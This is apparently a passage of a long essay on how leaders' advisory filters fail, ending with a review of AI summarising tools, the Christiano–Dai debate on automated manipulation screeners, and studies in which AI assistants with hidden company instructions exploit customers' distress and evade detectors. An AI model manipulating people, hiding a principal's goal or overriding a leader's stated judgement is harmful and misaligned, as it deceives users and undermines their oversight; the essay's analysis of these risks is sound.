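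Thirty years later, *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002), which George wrote with Eric Stern, concluded that practices associated with multiple advocacy had helped uncover avoidable errors. It also conceded that governments had applied the design so unevenly that it was difficult to evaluate. Because George was assessing his own design, this concession is more believable than the favorable conclusion.

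A leader can also hold the debate and ignore it. Lyndon Johnson regularly heard George Ball, his under secretary of state, argue against escalating the war in Vietnam, but escalated it anyway. James Thomson, who had worked in Johnson's White House, wrote in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) that these sessions left everyone content, because Ball felt he had done his duty and the others felt they had listened to the opposing case.

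### What a second adviser adds

In the earlier budget example, the water minister always wanted £100 million more than the right amount, and so could credibly say only whether the right amount was below or above £300 million. Suppose the prime minister also consults a Treasury minister, who knows the right amount but always wants to spend £100 million less than that.

The prime minister asks the water minister whether the right amount is very low, and asks the Treasury minister whether it is very high. For each minister, saying yes means admitting something that goes against his own wishes. On a scale from 0 to 1, let *a* be the boundary below which the water minister admits that the amount is very low. By symmetry, the Treasury minister admits that it is very high when it is above 1 − *a*.

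If the water minister admits it, the prime minister spends the midpoint, *a*/2. If neither minister admits anything, the truth lies between *a* and 1 − *a*, and he spends ½. By the same halfway rule as before, the budget the water minister wants when the truth is exactly *a* must lie midway between these two:

*a* + 0.1 = ½ × (*a*/2 + ½) = *a*/4 + ¼

*a* = 0.2

The prime minister can now distinguish three ranges: below £200 million, £200 million to £800 million, and above £800 million. His average squared error falls from about 0.031 with one adviser to about 0.019 with two. The middle range is still wide, but he is much less likely to spend heavily on sound dams or almost nothing on crumbling ones.

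In *A Model Of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) found that consulting two experts in turn, rather than just one, always helps if their biases are opposed and never helps if they are biased in the same direction. An energy minister who also wanted to spend more on dams would add nothing to what the water minister said. Even opposed experts withhold some information if each speaks only once, but letting them rebut each other can reveal all of it. That is a good reason to put both in the room instead of reading their memos separately.

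Krishna and Morgan warned in an earlier version of the paper, *A Model of Expertise* (1999), that "a cabinet of extremists is of no value". In the dam example, once one minister wants £250 million too much and the other £250 million too little, *a* falls to zero. Neither can then credibly admit anything, and the prime minister learns nothing from hearing them argue.

*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) showed that a leader can do better when a decision has several parts. Suppose the prime minister has to set budgets for dams and roads, and two ministers each know the right amount for both. The water minister wants too much for dams but agrees with the prime minister about roads. The transport minister wants too much for roads but agrees about dams. The prime minister should ask the water minister about roads and the transport minister about dams, because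 neither then has a reason to lie. The same approach works when a minister is biased about both budgets, provided that the two ministers' biases don't fall along the same line.

This result depends on the prime minister being free to set any budgets. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) showed that it can fail when the choices are limited, as they are in any real budget. Some schemes that make experts tell the truth are also fragile, because the leader must punish any disagreement by making a decision both experts hate. Honest experts often disagree slightly, so such a leader would regularly make terrible decisions. But Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019) proved in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk* that if full honesty is possible at all, it is possible with only small punishments for small disagreements, even when choices are limited and the leader is unsure of the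 experts' biases.

In practice, the water and transport ministers might agree over lunch to support each other's inflated figures. Two honest advisers might also get their figures from the same engineer, so the prime minister hears one opinion twice. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Park and Squintani, 2024) examines a leader's choice between an adviser with views close to his own, whose information is imprecise or overlaps with his, and a more biased adviser with better or more independent information. Neither is always the right choice, but a leader who appoints only friends is likely to get a lot of overlapping information.

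### Churchill's boxes

A leader can also bypass his advisers and read the evidence himself. In August 1940 Winston Churchill told his staff that he didn't want the intelligence authorities to sift and summarize certain reports for him. His assistant Desmond Morton was to see everything and send him important items as "authentic documents", in their original form. From that autumn Stewart Menzies, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, sent him locked boxes of German messages, many of them enciphered on the Enigma machine, that codebreakers at Bletchley Park had decrypted. Even Churchill's private secretaries weren't supposed to open the boxes.

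In late March 1941, just after Yugoslavia joined Germany's alliance, the Germans ordered three of their five armoured divisions in Romania to move to southern Poland. Two days later, officers in Belgrade overthrew the Yugoslav government, and the Germans cancelled the move. Churchill concluded from a single message about these orders that Hitler had wanted the divisions in Poland to attack the Soviet Union, and he had a warning sent to Stalin. British military intelligence took until about June to agree. Stalin never did, because Golikov had taught him to expect British tricks.

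Six weeks later Churchill was misled by a decrypt that reached him by the same route. In it, the German general Friedrich Paulus described Erwin Rommel's troops in North Africa as exhausted and short of supplies. Churchill pressed his commander in the Middle East, Archibald Wavell, to attack. Wavell's offensive in June failed within three days, and Churchill replaced him. The decrypt was genuine, but Churchill couldn't learn from it how well Rommel's anti-tank guns would work or how often the new British tanks would break down, which were questions for the staff whose summaries he distrusted.

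Bletchley Park soon produced far more than Churchill could read, so he still depended on a gatekeeper. Menzies chose what went into the box, and he had good reason to include his service's triumphs. The arrangement was still valuable because Churchill could compare some of the originals with what his advisers told him about them. A leader can do that with a few documents a week, but it takes time and tempts him to overrule people who know more than the documents contain.

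### The Pentagon's own reading of Iraq and al-Qaeda

Before the invasion of Iraq, staff working for Douglas Feith, the US under secretary of defence for policy, reviewed the intelligence on Iraq's links with al-Qaeda. They thought the CIA had underrated the connection. In August 2002 they briefed Donald Rumsfeld and then George Tenet, the director of the CIA. In September they briefed the deputy national security adviser and the vice president's chief of staff at the White House. There they included a slide they had left out of Tenet's briefing, which criticised how the intelligence agencies assessed the evidence.

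Some of their evidence was poor. At a U.S. Senate hearing in February 2007, Senator Carl Levin said that Feith's office had treated an alleged meeting in Prague between the hijacker Mohammed Atta and an Iraqi intelligence officer as "key" evidence that Iraq took part in the September 11 attacks. The agencies doubted that the meeting happened and had said so in reports for the government's highest officials. Levin was a Democrat who had accused Feith's office of this in 2004 (Levin, 2007, *Statement of Senator Carl Levin at the Senate Armed Services Committee Briefing*), so he had his own reasons to want the accusation confirmed.

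The Defense Department's inspector general largely confirmed it. *IG Report on DoD Intel Office Declassified* (Aftergood, 2007) quotes the inspector general's finding that the office had produced and disseminated "alternative intelligence assessments", some of them inconsistent with the agencies' consensus, and that this was "inappropriate". The briefings hadn't made the disagreement clear. But the inspector general also found the work legal and authorised, which was the headline of the Pentagon's own account, DVIDS's *IG Report* (2007).

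Feith called it "bizarre" to describe authorised work as inappropriate, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pentagon*. His former office, the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, had already sent the inspector general a long rebuttal. *OUSD(P) Comments on Draft of a Proposed Report* (2007) opens with a list of "key errors" in the inspector general's draft.

He had a reasonable point about the principle. The agencies were about to produce a badly wrong estimate of Iraq's weapons and would have benefited from tougher critics. A rule that only intelligence agencies may interpret intelligence would have protected that mistake from outside criticism. But Feith's staff criticised the CIA at a meeting where nobody from the CIA could reply, and left the criticism out when they met its director. If Tenet had seen the slide and gone to the White House with them, the bypass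 would have been much closer to multiple advocacy, and the Prague story would probably have looked weak.

### Israel's devil's advocates

Israel redesigned its system after a single adviser, Military Intelligence, failed it. When Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October 1973, most of Israel's reserves were still at home. A commission under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court, reported the following April that Military Intelligence had held too firmly to one theory. The theory was that Egypt wouldn't go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria wouldn't go to war without Egypt.

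The commission found that Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence, had also misled the army by promising ample warning of any war, a promise he had no grounds to make. Israel had secret listening devices in Egypt to provide such warning, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, said he had understood from Zeira that they were working. Zeira had kept them switched off, apparently because he feared Egypt would find them. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph, using commission papers that Israel released decades later, calls the devices the missing link in explaining the surprise. Zeira disputed his share of the blame for the rest of his career.

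The filter had also failed lower in the chain of command. In early October, Binyamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in Southern Command, wrote two papers arguing that Egypt's military exercise might be cover for an attack. His superior left them out of the command's reports.

The best warning came by another route. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, answered to the prime minister, Golda Meir, not to Zeira. Its director flew to London to meet an Egyptian source and sent word in the early hours of 6 October that war would begin that day. Israel might have had no warning without this separate route, which gave it the morning to start calling up reserves.

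The commission recommended removing Zeira and ending Military Intelligence's near-monopoly on assessment. Israel strengthened research in the foreign ministry and the Mossad, and Military Intelligence set up a small devil's advocate unit whose Aramaic name means roughly "the opposite is likely". Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of research in Military Intelligence, described the unit in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). Its experienced officers argued against the prevailing assessment and sent their papers straight to the director and senior decision-makers, so no department head could hold them back.

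The new arrangements didn't prevent a second surprise, Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023, fifty years and a day after the first. The Israeli military's inquiries, published in February 2025, concluded that Military Intelligence had wrongly believed Hamas was deterred and uninterested in a full-scale war. The New York Times had already reported that Israel had obtained Hamas's attack plan more than a year earlier, and that a colonel had dismissed an analyst's warning about it as imaginary. An outside panel led by the retired general Sami Turgeman said in November 2025 that the information Israel held should have led to an alert. Benjamin Netanyahu's office says that nobody told him about the overnight warning signs until the attack had begun.

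According to Israeli press reports, the devil's advocate unit did write warnings in the weeks before the attack. If so, the unit did its job, but its readers failed to heed it. People whose job is to disagree are often ignored, and simple probability helps explain why. Suppose readers start with a 10% chance that an assessment is wrong. If the unit objects to every assessment, its objections give them no information, and the chance should stay at 10%. But if it objects to 90% of wrong assessments and only 30% of right ones, an objection triples the odds, and the chance rises to 25%. A devil's advocate therefore has to let most assessments pass if he wants people to listen when he objects.

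The rival agencies didn't help much either. Shin Bet, the domestic security service, shared responsibility for Gaza and also failed to raise the alarm, as it admitted in its own inquiry in March 2025. It had made much the same assumption about Hamas, so Israel's several assessments of Gaza weren't independent.

### Whether better procedure goes with better results

These cases were all disasters or near-disasters, so they can't show whether leaders who consult more widely usually do better. Several researchers have tried to answer that question quantitatively.

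Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, examined presidential decisions in 19 crises between 1945 and 1975. They checked historical accounts of each crisis for seven symptoms of bad decision-making, such as ignoring alternatives, searching poorly for information and failing to plan for setbacks. Outside experts rated how each crisis had affected American interests and international conflict. Crises with more symptoms tended to end worse on both measures, with correlations of roughly 0.6, which is strong for a study of history.

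That finding depends on the accounts being right. In *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, Welch (1989) argued that new evidence showed the sources behind the score for the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to be incomplete. That crisis was the best documented of the 19, so if its sources were unreliable, the others might be worse. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) rejected this in *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, accusing Welch of "major errors" in the subtitle. The dispute shows how much the finding depends on one person's reading of a few books. Historians also know how each crisis ended, and may look harder for sloppy procedure when it ended badly.

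Schafer and Crichlow's *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (2002) used later cases and more judges. They used case studies to score 31 decisions made from 1975 to 1993, and had 21 foreign policy experts rate the outcomes. Group structure and information handling were both significantly related to the outcomes, while the situation the leaders faced mattered very little. Their earlier study of the original 19 crises, *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), had traced errors in handling information to conditions such as closed-mindedness and the lack of a tradition of impartial leadership. Their 2010 book, *Groupthink versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*, extended the research to 39 cases and again found that good procedure went with good outcomes.

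*Bureaucracies at War* (Jost, 2024), the largest study, classifies how leaders in 152 countries dealt with diplomats, soldiers and spies from 1946 to 2015. In "integrated" systems, officials have regular access to the leader and can check each other's information. In "siloed" systems, they report to the leader but can't see each other's work. In "fragmented" systems, the leader largely shuts them out. States have missed their goals in more than half of the crises they have started since the Second World War. States with integrated systems were significantly less likely to start a crisis in which they missed their goals.

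Jost supports the statistics with 17 case studies. In 1962 the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, pushed outposts into territory that China also claimed. His defence advisers feared that India couldn't hold them, but he had kept the military at a distance, and India lost the war that followed. India had a National Security Council by the time of its 2001–02 crisis with Pakistan, and it handled that crisis better. Before Pakistan's 1999 operation at Kargil, the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, heard the army's plan, but silos left him no good way to test it against his diplomats' knowledge that other countries would not tolerate the operation.

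Jost also explains why leaders choose bad systems. Well-informed officials can embarrass a leader, oppose him in public or, in some countries, overthrow him. A leader who fears his officials may therefore prefer to know less. Nearly two in five leaders since 1946 changed their system from one type to another, so leaders don't simply inherit their systems.

Mastro (2025), in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, admires the book but objects that it treats officials' information as clearer than it usually is. Officials can be as wrong as leaders, and leaders often dismiss accurate reports that don't fit their beliefs. Stalin and the readers of Israel's devil's advocates would be good examples.

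Orderly procedure can correlate with good outcomes even if it has no effect on them. Suppose leaders face 100 easy crises, of which 80% end well, and 100 hard ones, of which 40% do, regardless of procedure. They follow an orderly procedure in 75 of the easy crises but only 25 of the hard ones, because hard crises leave less time. Then 70 of the 100 crises handled with an orderly procedure will end well, compared with 50 of the 100 handled without one.

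Schafer and Crichlow's result on situations partly answers this, since they looked for such an effect and found little. *Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises* (2022) also allowed for the balance of power and the setting of each conflict, and still found that the structure of the president's advice was related to how much violence the United States used. Jost's data have a different problem. If secure leaders choose integrated systems, they may also be less tempted to start reckless crises, and an effect of their security would then be mistaken for an effect of the system.

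Procedure probably matters, because different researchers found the same pattern in different cases with different measures. The studies can't be used to estimate how many failures a president would avoid by adopting multiple advocacy. They also provide little evidence on whether to have one gatekeeper or several, since a good chief of staff might run an integrated system as the only gatekeeper.

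### Warning signs

A leader can't wait for a cross-national study to find out whether his own filter has failed. George listed malfunctions that somebody in the president's office should watch for, and several of them are visible from the leader's chair:

- Advisers agree quickly, or arrive with a unanimous recommendation that they have plainly settled beforehand.
- Nobody has argued for an unpopular option.
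- Everything the leader knows about a subject has come through one channel.
- Only the people who want a plan have checked the assumptions behind it.

The cases in earlier sections suggest a few more signs of a failed filter. Bad news stops arriving although conditions haven't improved. Ministers complain that they can't get an appointment, or give up asking for one. Someone who lost an argument reads the summary and doesn't recognise his own case.

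The most useful sign of a failed filter may be how often the leader first learns an important fact from the press. Reporters will sometimes learn things before any government does, so a single instance proves little. The leader should ask each time whether anyone in the building already knew. If nobody did, the government has a problem with collecting information. If somebody knew days before the leader read it in a newspaper, the filter stopped it, and an aide can trace where. If Trump did learn from the media that Iran had damaged five American refuelling planes, he had reason to ask. Keeping a tally takes a few minutes a week, but the aide who keeps it shouldn't be the one who decides which papers reach the leader.

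### Auditing what the filter rejected

Warning signs help only if the leader notices something odd. A more direct check is to audit what he didn't see, most simply by reading a random sample of the rejected material.

Suppose Downing Street's staff reject 10,000 letters a week, and an auditor reads 60 of them and finds no mistakes. If 5% of the rejections were mistakes, the chance of a clean sample would be 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 5%, but that could still mean nearly 500 wrongly rejected letters a week. A clean sample of 300, five times as large, would lower the limit to about 1%, or 100 letters.

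Random samples are good at finding habits, such as a clerk throwing away everything written by hand, but poor at finding a single suppressed warning. A sample of 60 has a 0.6% chance of including the engineer's letter about the dam. To catch a letter like that, the auditor should read a much larger share of the papers where a gatekeeper has something at stake, starting with the subjects on which he has given strong advice and the people he dislikes.

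An auditor can also test the filter by asking, say, ten officials to submit sound but unwelcome papers by the ordinary route, then checking how many reach the leader, how late and in what form. Haldeman's successors might have learned more from one such test than from years of assurances that nothing important got lost. The auditor can't do this often, because staff will resent it and the papers have to be real enough to be worth the leader's time.

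To catch steering, the auditor has to compare summaries with their originals, as the 2005 commission on Iraq did with the President's Daily Briefs. He could pick five summaries a month and ask the people who wrote the originals what is missing. This is slow, and with secret material it gives one more person access to everything, including the kind of private details Olly Robbins wanted to protect. A sensible compromise is to let the auditor see the recommendation and the summary, and require him to ask for the rest.

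To learn what analysts decided not to write, someone has to ask them, preferably someone who can't affect their promotion and will report their answers without naming them. The leader then has to hear the results without trying to work out who complained.

The auditor also needs some protection, because he becomes another layer of the filter if the chief of staff appoints him, chooses the sample and edits his findings. The auditor should choose the sample at random, serve a fixed term and report to the leader in person. He should also send a copy of his findings to someone outside the office, such as the cabinet secretary, in case the leader would rather not know what he found.

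## Whether an AI can recognise manipulation and summarise fairly

An auditor who can read only 60 of 10,000 rejected letters might reasonably ask an AI to read the other 9,940. The AI would need to tell manipulation from honest argument and summarise a letter without changing its meaning. Governments already use AI to summarise but, as far as they have said publicly, don't yet use it to judge whether somebody is manipulating a leader.

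### What governments use AI for

The British government named one of its first AI tools after ministers' red boxes. Redbox searched official papers and summarised them into briefings, and its developers hoped to give it to every civil servant, according to the BBC's *AI chatbot for civil servants moves a step closer*. DSIT's *Redbox*, the official record of the tool, says staff could also ask for redrafts and translations. Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far* reports that thousands of officials used it at its peak.

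The team that built Redbox retired it in December 2025. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* lists Redbox and Parlex, which searched decades of parliamentary debates, among several pilots the technology department closed.

No single tool replaced Redbox. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes how the Department for Business and Trade had already adapted the code for its own staff, in a version now called DBT Assist. Its Submissions Checker looks for weak arguments and thin evidence in papers written for ministers, much as a staff secretary does before sending a memo back. A policy adviser called it "an independent pair of eyes", though the quote was published by the department that built the tool. Dennen and Chernbumroong also point out that an official who puts an AI summary in a submission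 has his own name on it. A minister may therefore already be reading text that began as an AI summary, with an official answerable for it.

Other departments use AI on a larger scale for routine work. The tax authority started with 32,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot assistant and planned to have 50,000 in 2026 (Horton, 2025, *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout*). Probation officers used another tool to summarise more than 150,000 meetings in about five months. Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* puts the time saved at over 25,000 hours, or about ten minutes a meeting.

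In April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that the agency had used AI to produce its first intelligence report without human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). He expected AI "co-workers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reports that they would help draft assessments and verify findings, while people kept the important decisions. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) quotes Ellis as saying that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". This is hard to reconcile with a report no analyst wrote, though that report may have needed little analysis.

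The agency's director, John Ratcliffe, wants to adopt AI quickly and has said that a risk-free approach to new technology "doesn't exist" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). The CIA already has a system called OSIRIS that summarises public sources and answers analysts' questions about them. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* reports that some AI-generated products now reach senior policymakers "with minimal human involvement". If that is right, some of the people who used to handle reports on their way up no longer do.

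At least one head of government has consulted chatbots directly. Ulf Kristersson, as prime minister of Sweden, told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion. His spokesman said he didn't give them sensitive information. Kristersson chose the questions and still had his officials' advice, so the chatbots weren't gatekeepers. They were closer to a way around his staff, though an unusual one, because no aide saw the answers and there was no original document to check them against.

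All these tools summarise, draft, search or check. Blocking is a different job, and its errors are harder to correct. If an AI writes a misleading summary of the engineer's letter about the dam, a suspicious prime minister can still ask for the original, but if the AI blocks the letter, he has no reason to ask. Offices have let software block junk mail for decades, but that software looks for fraud and viruses, not for a well-written argument meant to change a minister's mind. A summary can also have much the same effect as blocking if it says only "a complaint about the dam", because the prime minister then has little reason to read the letter.

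### Christiano's automated readers

In 2021 Paul Christiano and Wei Dai debated online whether software could catch that kind of argument. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, and Dai is a computer engineer who did early work on digital money. Christiano had written a story about how AI might go wrong, and Dai asked how the people in it would avoid messages an AI had designed to manipulate them.

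Christiano imagined that several automated systems would usually screen a message before he saw it. They would identify the effect the sender intended, and he could then decide how to respond or whether to read it at all.

Christiano thought this possible because a manipulator has to be able to predict what his message will do. Suppose a forger works out that a certain letter would raise the chance of the prime minister signing the dam contract from 40% to 70%. An equally capable screener could make the same prediction, then look for anything in the letter that justifies the increase. If it finds only flattery and an invented deadline, it can warn the prime minister. In Christiano's view, recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. The screener should respond to a false claim by explaining the error, and to a threat by helping the target stick to whatever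 policy he had already chosen for threats.

Christiano said filtering was the smaller part of what he had in mind. People who wanted his attention would also have to leave a deposit or accept legal liability for harm. Suppose a lobbyist puts down £1,000 with every letter and loses it if anyone later shows that the letter was manipulative. Even if the defenders catch only one manipulative letter in ten, a campaign of 30 manipulative letters would cost him £3,000 on average, and his chance of escaping detection would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

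### Dai's patient correspondent

Dai asked Christiano to imagine that Dai had told an AI to write to Christiano in Dai's name, for years if necessary, until Christiano came to believe some ideology and started spreading it to his friends. The AI would also have to avoid anything likely to alert Christiano's systems. Each message would look like part of an ordinary conversation between two people about right and wrong. Dai asked what a screener could possibly say about such a message, and requested an example sentence.

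He tried to answer the question himself. A screener might keep a model of what the real Wei Dai would naturally say and flag anything unusual. But people change their minds, so the model would also have to predict how Dai's opinions would develop if nobody had tampered with him. If he reached a conclusion that the model hadn't predicted, his own AI might warn him that telling Christiano would make him look compromised and could get him blocked, and he might decide to keep quiet.

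If everybody had such systems, moral debate would depend more on what the filters let through than on what people thought. Dai feared that this could become permanent, because it would be hard to tell someone proposing a better filter from an attacker trying to weaken the existing one.

Golikov, who dismissed true warnings because they looked like British tricks, was a crude filter of this kind. But he screened information for one dictator, while Dai was worried about a filter on all communication between people.

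### Where Christiano granted a limit

Christiano replied that he would rather have a screener examine the effects of a message than the character of its sender. Suppose, in his example, that the prime minister would decide to spend £500 million on dams if he had unlimited time to think. A clever letter raises its readers' figure by £100 million, whatever the right figure is, so after reading it he says £600 million. A screener that knows as much about this effect as the letter's author can subtract the £100 million, and the attack fails. More generally, the author can't move such a screener's estimate in a predictable direction, because the screener has already allowed for any effect the author can predict.

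The arithmetic is correct, but an AI that acted on £500 million when the prime minister had said £600 million would be doing what Gary Cohn did with the Korea letter. It would be safer to tell the prime minister about the push and let him choose the figure. Christiano acknowledged that an AI's deference to people would have to be more complicated than treating their judgements as evidence, and that nobody has defined the ideal thinking that produces the £500 million.

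Dai's patient correspondent raises another difficulty. Christiano supposed that the attacker's AI drafts several messages that a sincere person might write and always sends the one that most helps its cause, so each message is natural and the dishonesty is only in the selection.

Suppose an undecided correspondent writes to the prime minister about the dam, and each of his letters is equally likely to favour or oppose it. An attacker posing as undecided drafts five letters each time and sends the one most favourable to the dam. His letter favours the dam unless all five drafts oppose it, which means about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). The chance that ten letters in a row favour the dam is about 0.1% for the undecided correspondent and 73% for the attacker, so the screener should become suspicious, as Christiano expected.

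But someone who has honestly concluded that the dam is a good idea would also write ten favourable letters. The screener never sees the drafts the attacker threw away, so it can't tell whether somebody chose these arguments to push in one direction or honest thinking leads there anyway. Christiano granted this, but thought the difficulty arises only when the right conclusion depends on things other people know and you and your AI don't, or when you want to defer to a process that involves other people.

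Heads of government are in that position for most of the day. Christiano also thought people could put off hard moral questions until the most dangerous period of AI development had passed, but a prime minister with a contract to sign on Friday can't wait that long. His approach still looks sound for disputes about facts, because the screener can suggest that someone drill into the rock. It is much weaker on whether cheap electricity is worth flooding a village, because drilling can't settle that. Christiano was only moderately optimistic. He thought the problem wasn't especially hard in principle but might still be too hard for civilisation to cope with.

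### How persuasive AI already is

Both men assumed that AI would become very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who talked to an ordinary member of the public moved 4.7 points towards the proposal, those who talked to an elite debater moved 8.3, and those who talked to an AI moved about 13. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000.

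For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They still lost to it by 4.1 points.

The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write about as much as the coached debaters and take as long. It then tied with them. It normally wrote 294 words in under a second, whereas the debaters had written 54 words in a minute and a half. Under the restriction, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. People were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with the feeling that the partner had lied.

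The effect extended to small donations. People who could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children gave 21 pence more after talking to an AI and 7 pence more after talking to a professional canvasser. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect on opinions was no longer detectable, and neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

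The participants were paid survey volunteers rather than presidents, and the debaters were strangers to them, unlike the old friends and trusted aides who usually influence leaders. AI's lead was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. The result is still relevant to a private office, because if AI persuades by volume, the old practice of reducing everything to half a page takes away much of its advantage. But an AI restricted to short, slow messages was still as good as coached champions, and a summary won't help if it repeats the false claims. The fading of the effect suggests that one conversation may not matter much by the time a leader decides, but Dai's attacker would keep writing, which these experiments didn't test.

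A smaller trial, reported in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), had 233 people discuss imaginary purchases or personal problems with an AI. Some of the AIs had secret instructions to steer people towards a bad option. On purchases, people who talked to these AIs moved to a harmful choice in about 60% of cases. With a neutral AI, the figure was 28% according to the paper's results section, but 36% according to its abstract. Adding a list of known psychological tricks to the secret instructions made little difference.

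Most participants found the manipulative advisers helpful, including 87% of those who discussed purchases with the AI that had no list of tricks. Only 13% of that group mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, although nobody had specifically asked them to look for one.

### Whether AI can detect manipulation

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) reports the test closest to Christiano's proposal. The paper examines AI assistants that companies put on their websites. In one example, a customer who is short of money asks an airline's assistant whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without other instructions, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When the airline had secretly told it to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and cited the customer's lack of money as the reason.

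Researchers recorded which of two options each of 15 models preferred, told the model to promote the other one for a company, and collected 619,600 replies to customers who had mentioned a weakness or its opposite. The weaknesses were distress, money trouble, ignorance of the subject and having nobody to ask. Fourteen models pushed the company's option, and 12 of those used a customer's distress or money trouble to do it.

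In the next test, a detector read replies that all pushed an option and had to pick out those that exploited what the customer had said about himself, rather than using ordinary salesmanship. Random guessing would be right half the time. Small language models trained on labelled examples were right 79% of the time from the reply alone, and 83% when they could also read the customer's message. General-purpose models that were simply asked the question were right at most 62% of the time.

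That last figure counts against the simplest version of Christiano's argument. One of the untrained judges, Gemini 3.6 Flash, judged some replies written by itself and two related models, and got 58% of them right. A model that can write manipulative sales talk can't necessarily recognise it. The trained detectors were much smaller but did much better, so the text did contain evidence of manipulation, and training in what to look for mattered more than general ability.

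Jiang and colleagues also tested whether a detector could tell that the company was behind a push. They measured how often it scored a company-directed push higher than one the model had come up with itself, so guessing would again produce 50%. When the company had openly told the assistant its goal, trained detectors scored about 94% on models they had never seen. When the company also told the assistant to hide the goal and write like a neutral adviser, the score fell to 53%. Two people who tried 50 of the hidden cases got 56% and 66% right. The exploitation itself remained about as easy to detect as before.

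This supports Christiano's preference for judging effects rather than senders. A screener might be able to warn a prime minister that a letter plays on his fears, but not that a contractor paid for it. Training detectors on several styles of concealment raised the score from 53% to 84%, so the weakness isn't permanent, but an attacker can keep inventing new styles.

Detectors also did worse on weaknesses they hadn't trained on. Leaving one of the four out of training reduced the score for spotting exploitation from 84% to 73%. A prime minister's particular weaknesses, such as vanity or fear of the next election, weren't among the four. The detectors were also more likely to miss exploitative replies to vulnerable customers than to other customers, perhaps because comforting and exploitative sentences both mention the person's trouble.

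The conversations were artificial, lasted one reply and offered only two options, so they were much simpler than Dai's attack. The judges also weren't the most capable models of late 2026. A stronger model might do better without training, but it isn't safe to assume so.

Other research suggests that subtlety matters more for detection than whether a machine wrote the text. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, compared persuasive writing by people and AI in six languages. Automatic detectors could catch openly persuasive AI text more easily than human writing, but consistently did worse when the AI text was subtle. Most tests of manipulation have used simulations or formal debates rather than everyday questions, where hidden manipulation is probably most common, according to *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026). An AI that screens a leader's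 post would mostly encounter subtle attempts at manipulation, because clumsy ones already fail.

### Errors in AI summaries

An AI that can't recognise manipulation might still summarise well. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is the best-known recent test of how AI handles current affairs. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31%, and 20% had major errors of fact or were out of date. Some answers named Francis as the current pope after he had died. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

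The 45% fault rate can't be applied directly to summaries in a red box. Many of the problems arose because the assistants had to find the news before describing it, whereas a private secretary would give the AI the paper to summarise. The answers also date from the middle of 2025, and newer models may well do better.

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts to see whether the summaries drew broader conclusions. For example, "the treatment helped the patients in this trial" might become "the treatment helps patients". Three of the models overgeneralised in between 26% and 73% of cases. Asking for accuracy didn't solve the problem, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

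The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high (4.85) in AI summaries as in summaries written by people. The difference in rates is smaller than the difference in odds. If 10% of human summaries overgeneralised, which is odds of one to nine, about 35% of AI summaries would.

This kind of error is serious for a leader because it strips the doubt from a claim. If the engineer writes that water leaked from two of nine boreholes, summarising this as "the rock leaks" makes her sound more certain than she is. When the contractor's geologist then reports seven dry boreholes, the two seem to contradict each other, although both are describing the same rock. Human editors do the same thing to intelligence reports, so an office needs to know whether humans or models do it less. On this evidence humans did it less, but they were experts writing about science with time to do it well,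 and the models tested are now at least a year and a half old.

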